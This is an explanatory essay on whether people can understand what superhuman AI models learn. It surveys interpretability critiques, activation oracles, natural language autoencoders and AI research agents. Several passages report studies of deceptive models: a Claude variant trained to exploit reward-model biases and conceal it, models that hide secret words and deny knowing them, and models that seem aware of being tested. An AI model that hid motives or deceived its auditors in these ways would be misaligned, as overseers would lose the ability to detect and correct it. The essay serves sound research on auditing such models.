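People often catch a false explanation because it implies something they know is untrue. Nobody needed statistics to see that the salmon analysis had gone wrong, because everyone knew the salmon was dead. Similarly, any club player would reject an explanation of a chess network that implied the queen was worthless.

This check is much weaker for a superhuman model, because a surprising explanation may be either false or a true one that people haven't discovered. Goodfire's team could test its unexpected finding about fragment length on other people's blood samples. Without such a test, the team would have had to choose between trusting the method and trusting its own expectations, and always trusting expectations would mean rejecting the discoveries it hoped to make.

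Rival explanations are also harder to tell apart when a model's capabilities exceed human ones. As with the two probes in the vault example, a feature that responds to obvious sabotage in programs might represent sabotage itself or only what reviewers would find suspicious. One example of sabotage that an expert finds and other reviewers miss might be enough to decide between the two, but for such models there may be no such expert.

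Some checks don't require anyone to know the answer. Researchers can still run their methods on randomized copies of a superhuman model and report every explanation that passes their tests. If all of these explanations imply that a program is dangerous, an overseer can act without knowing which is correct. If they disagree, the overseer at least knows not to rely on any one of them.

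## Explanations too large for one person, and AI systems that explain

Even if researchers found the one correct explanation of a superhuman skill, it might be too long for anyone to follow. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) uses this possibility to argue against the whole field.

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the premise that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain. It has an enormous number of parts that influence each other weakly, and its abilities come from how the parts work together. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect that following individual neurons will work no better.

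People also struggle to explain their own choices. A driver who picks one of two adjacent parking spots often can't say why, because many small influences affected the decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model that is about as complex as a person. They add that a model's reasoning may not consist of steps a person could grasp.

Their next premise is that a one-paragraph explanation of an advanced model would be about a billion times shorter than the model, since the weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation also tends to keep the common patterns and lose the exceptions. Much of a model's size goes toward cases that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those cases.

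The premise about size is the least convincing, because an explanation of one skill can leave out the vast number of other facts and skills in a language model's weights. The clock algorithm fits in a few formulas. People can also learn from explanations much longer than a paragraph, as medical students do. The premise about exceptions is harder to answer. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice worked only because a black pawn stood on h6, and a summary such as "exploit small weaknesses" omits such details.

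Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that the Chinchilla model used for one task, but the neurons' performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to get fewer resources. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. This method is more useful for controlling a trait people can name than for finding a concept that has no name.

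In online discussions of AI safety, people have argued more broadly that a useful network will always be larger than anyone's understanding of it, because a person who understood everything it did could write it as an ordinary program and wouldn't need the network. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody can write down how the best programs choose their moves.

Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026). Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn also thinks that new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions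 into manageable chunks.

### Getting by with less than the whole

Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts much of the argument from complexity but not its conclusion. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. He doesn't expect researchers to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones. But understanding even 90% of what happens in a model would help people test it, monitor it and investigate its failures. He adds that no other safety approach can guarantee a model isn't deceptive either, so developers should combine several imperfect safeguards.

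Even small explanations can be uncertain. Nanda co-wrote the first of three successive accounts of the networks that combine reorderings. When asked about the three, Nanda said, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

A partial explanation is more useful to a scientist than to an overseer. If DNA fragment length does reveal Alzheimer's disease, doctors can use it even if Pleiades has learned many other signs that nobody has found. But an overseer who understands most of a model may still miss sabotage that depends on the rest.

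Been Kim replies that people can learn at least part of what they don't yet know, if someone picks the right part. Kim borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", which covers tasks a learner can't do alone but can do with guidance. The grandmasters' puzzles were an attempt to teach within that zone. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to colleagues.

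Formal verification doesn't require people to understand the network. A program called a model checker examines all of it, including the parts nobody can interpret, and tries to prove that it has some property. People need to understand only the program that checks the proof. The limits of the compact proofs described earlier probably apply here too. A successful proof would let people rely on the network without learning anything from it.

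Another option is to extract only what people can understand and build on that. This might work for a model of how some part of the world behaves, but it would work badly for go, where most of a program's strength could be in what people had to leave out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful than Nanda. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But Amodei also thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so interpretability might come too late. Since then, Anthropic and others have put much of their effort into getting AI models to do the explaining.

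### Labels written by machines

Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei thought was a small fraction of the total. A person who spent one minute labeling each of those 30 million would need about 250 working years. Language models therefore usually write the labels, as in the tests on random networks.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) labels features without the example passages that those tests used. It adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal state and has the model complete the phrase "The target concept is:". The model learns to do this from existing labels, so it may also learn their mistakes.

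*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a label can pass the usual prediction test by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature detects. For example, the label "fish" might pass for a feature that responds to fishermen's fingers.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues developed a general-purpose version in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They fine-tuned a copy of the model they wanted to study, feeding it the original's activations along with a question in English. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training includes conversations about activations, yes-or-no tasks, and predicting the text before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested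 the oracle on questions unlike those in its training. In one test, it had to extract a secret word from a model that hinted at the word but never stated it.

If an oracle doesn't report a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, in which a concept is present in the activations but the oracle doesn't report it. Oracles can also give false answers to questions. When Anthropic researchers asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

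### Translating activations into English

The most ambitious AI explainers so far work without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Anthropic has used to audit new Claude models before release.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single list of activations and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those passages and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activations are close to the originals. The researchers measure this by the share of variance explained:

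$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean}}$$

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the share is 0.7. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores kept rising. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries. The explanations therefore begin as one model's guesses about another, in ordinary English, and may be poorly suited to expressing a concept that English lacks.

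To test whether the explanations contained hidden codes, the team paraphrased them or translated them into French. Either change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the explanations' ordinary meaning.

The method's most convincing success was helping researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. For one message that mentioned vodka, the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker even before reaching that word. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. The explanations had led to a prediction about the training data, which anyone with access to the data could check without examining the model.

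But many details in the explanations are false. The verbalizer's output for a two-line poem about a rabbit included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that isn't in the poem. Claims about a text's general theme are more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur in the explanations for several neighboring words are more reliable than those that appear once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. They don't know whether claims about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

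Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested its method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a secret motive. Researchers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that grade AI systems, and then taught it to exploit 47 of those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover why the model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the method's explanations and less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In both cases, it had no access to the training data that had implanted the motive.

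That is a real gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, far short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems. The team also knew from earlier work which layer represented the motive, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know. Explanations of a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea behind them.

The amount of text to generate and read is a further obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each list of activations, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens, which a person or, more likely, another model would have to read.

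### Reading the model or guessing from the text

An explainer can give correct answers without learning anything from the model it is supposed to explain. Activations often contain enough information to recover the input text, and the explainer can answer from that text using its own knowledge. Researchers call this text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for it with questions such as which currency a country uses. An explainer they trained to read a Llama model's activations answered 64% correctly on average. The same model, given only the original text and the question, also scored 64%. With Ministral, the explainer scored 61% and the model given only the text and question scored 68%. These questions therefore can't be used to tell whether an explainer reads activations at all.

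Li and colleagues then gave the explainer and the model under study different knowledge. The explainer's answers often reflected its own knowledge instead of the other model's. This is a serious problem for superhuman models, because an explainer that lacks the superhuman knowledge may substitute a familiar idea. Starting the explainer as a copy of the superhuman model reduces the problem, but the copy may also have the original's faults.

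Explainers can sometimes draw on a model's activations, not just the text it was given. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without stating it. The researchers gave all three the same text and applied a verbalizer trained only on the original model to their activations. The verbalizer gave three different answers. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

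*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer to the differences between the activations of models that keep a word secret and those of the original model. This revealed the word for most of the models. On the harder task of detecting that narrow fine-tuning had made a model misbehave more broadly, the method did better than one that used only the model's outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

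### A weaker auditor

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared looking inside a model with prompting it cleverly. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word. Another gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in other versions, a man. The third followed instructions written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols.

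A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. For the Base64 model, the team chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64. The experiment is a small-scale version of the superhuman case because the audited model had an ability the auditor lacked, though people can decode Base64 with ordinary software.

With ordinary prompts, the auditor guessed significantly better in most settings when it also received information from the model's activations, obtained either with sparse autoencoders or with tools that turn activations into the most closely related words. The tools helped little or not at all when the team applied them to the original model, which had no secret, so the improvement came from the secret-keeping model. Lists of words helped more than written descriptions of features, perhaps because these secrets were easy to put into single words. A new scientific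 concept might be harder to express that way.

When prompts asked for the secret directly, internal tools again helped with two of the three kinds of model, but simple prompting worked much better. The researchers began the model's reply themselves, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy apparently had less effect. These tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 secrets, but almost no method worked well on the secret word.

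Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, which leaves little to find in the activations. They also warn that training a model on a small set of examples can make its secret unrealistically easy to read. In an earlier draft, internal tools had a large advantage on the secret word, but it disappeared once the team mixed unrelated conversations into the training data.

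Nanda, a coauthor of the study, had already said that simple methods often beat sophisticated ones. However, prompting tricks only work if the model can state its secret, and they can't be used on AlphaZero, which doesn't take prompts. The models in this study had also learned secrecy in a single round of fine-tuning.

### A model as a teacher

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using conversation to teach people what a model has learned. The model would track what the person understands, detect confusion and choose the next explanation accordingly. In an imagined example, a version of AlphaZero can talk to a chess player. If it found that the player understood sacrifices but struggled with quiet positional moves, it might introduce a concept under a new name, such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that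 build up to it.

Conversation could have helped the grandmasters with the concepts they made no progress on, because a teacher can answer questions or try another example. But the talking AlphaZero is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. A language model attached to AlphaZero might describe a human way of playing that AlphaZero doesn't use, just as Claude explained addition by describing a human method that Claude doesn't use.

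Kim and colleagues accept that the approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behavior in a deceptive one, so they recommend direct inspection for high-stakes safety work. As a compromise, researchers could alter a model's internal parts while talking with it, as surgeons sometimes talk to a patient during brain surgery. The researchers could then compare the model's description of a change with the change's actual effect.

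Evaluation is also difficult because each person asks different questions and so gets a different lesson. Researchers could still test people with the model switched off and compare their results with those of others who studied the same material without talking to the model.

### Research agents

AI systems can also run the whole investigation. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of four AI agents that propose a hypothesis about a model, run experiments, check the results and decide what to revise. The system draws on a map of 13,000 earlier studies and a library of 32 methods. People set the research goals and can step in at any stage.

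In one investigation, Mechanist studied why language models sometimes confuse the truth with what someone believes. Suppose a model knows that the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey, and the prompt says that James believes it was in Los Angeles. Models sometimes give James's answer when asked for the truth, or the true answer when asked what James believes. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, Mechanist found separate attention heads for the two kinds of question.

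| Heads switched off | Accuracy on what James believes | Accuracy on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One head linked to other people's beliefs | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Heads linked to the truth | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Switching off either set barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so the damage was specific. This is good evidence that the heads matter for these questions. The perfect score in the last row also suggests that the two sets of heads compete.

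In another investigation, Mechanist found that a model can pass on unsafe behavior through training data that looks safe. Mechanist trained a model to give dangerous advice about chemistry laboratories, kept only the answers that passed a safety filter, and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for one trained on a normal model's safe answers.

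These new findings are about AI models, and people can understand them, but none is knowledge about the world that a model had and people lacked. Mechanist does make it practical to test many more hypotheses, which could help biologists with the thousands of unexplained features in protein models. But AI also does much of the checking. One of Mechanist's agents verifies each result, and another model, GPT-5.4, reviews it. To compare Mechanist with other systems, Wang and colleagues had both human experts and a model judge how reliably it reproduced 16 published papers, but human experts can grade such work only as long as they can follow it.

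### Checking the explainer

People who use an AI explainer have to trust it, but they can test its explanations of a model by using them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs. This works even in fields where nobody knows the right answers, because people can observe what the model does without knowing whether it is correct. If the explanation is that a model flags programs for connecting to the internet at night, a programmer can write some programs that do and some that don't, and see which ones the model flags. An explanation can pass many such tests and still be wrong about a rare case, which is where Hendrycks and Hiscott expect explanations to fail.

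Researchers can also check an explanation by intervening on the model. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". They replaced it with a feature for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the right standard because the result doesn't depend on the explanation being true.

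Reconstruction is a weaker test. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a list of activations while being wrong about what those activations do. Similarly, "the man in the red hat" may be enough to pick someone out of a crowd, but you can't learn his job from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test whether editing an explanation changes Claude's output. Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the verbalizer had described that plan. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment used an edit that didn't name the expected output. The user had asked Claude for an odd number,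 but Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common. However, Claude's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the setup, and the team couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

The team concludes that the explanation captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might represent the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, and that the edit would work in any of these cases. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's finding that on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 seemed aware of being tested. The explanations might reflect the benchmark's distinctive format rather than a belief about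 being tested.

Planting facts in a model, such as the secret words, tests whether an explainer can find something the model conceals. This is one of the few kinds of test with a known answer, but people can plant only facts they already know and can usually put into words. An explainer could pass every such test and still be unable to describe a concept that is new to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a model can't be put into words at all. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

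Researchers can also use an explainer or reconstructor that had no part in the original training. A verbalizer trained together with a reconstructor might come to use phrases that only that reconstructor can decode. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores explanations with both the original reconstructor and an independent one, on a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect reconstruction is 1. If the score drops sharply with the independent reconstructor, the explanation probably depended on such phrases. A high score wouldn't show that the explanation describes what the model does next, and the paper doesn't claim this.

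Independence matters for the explainers too. Two verbalizers that began as copies of the same model may have the same blind spots, so both could describe a program as safe because neither can report what the superhuman model detected. An explainer built from a different model is less likely to have those blind spots, but also less likely to have the superhuman model's knowledge.
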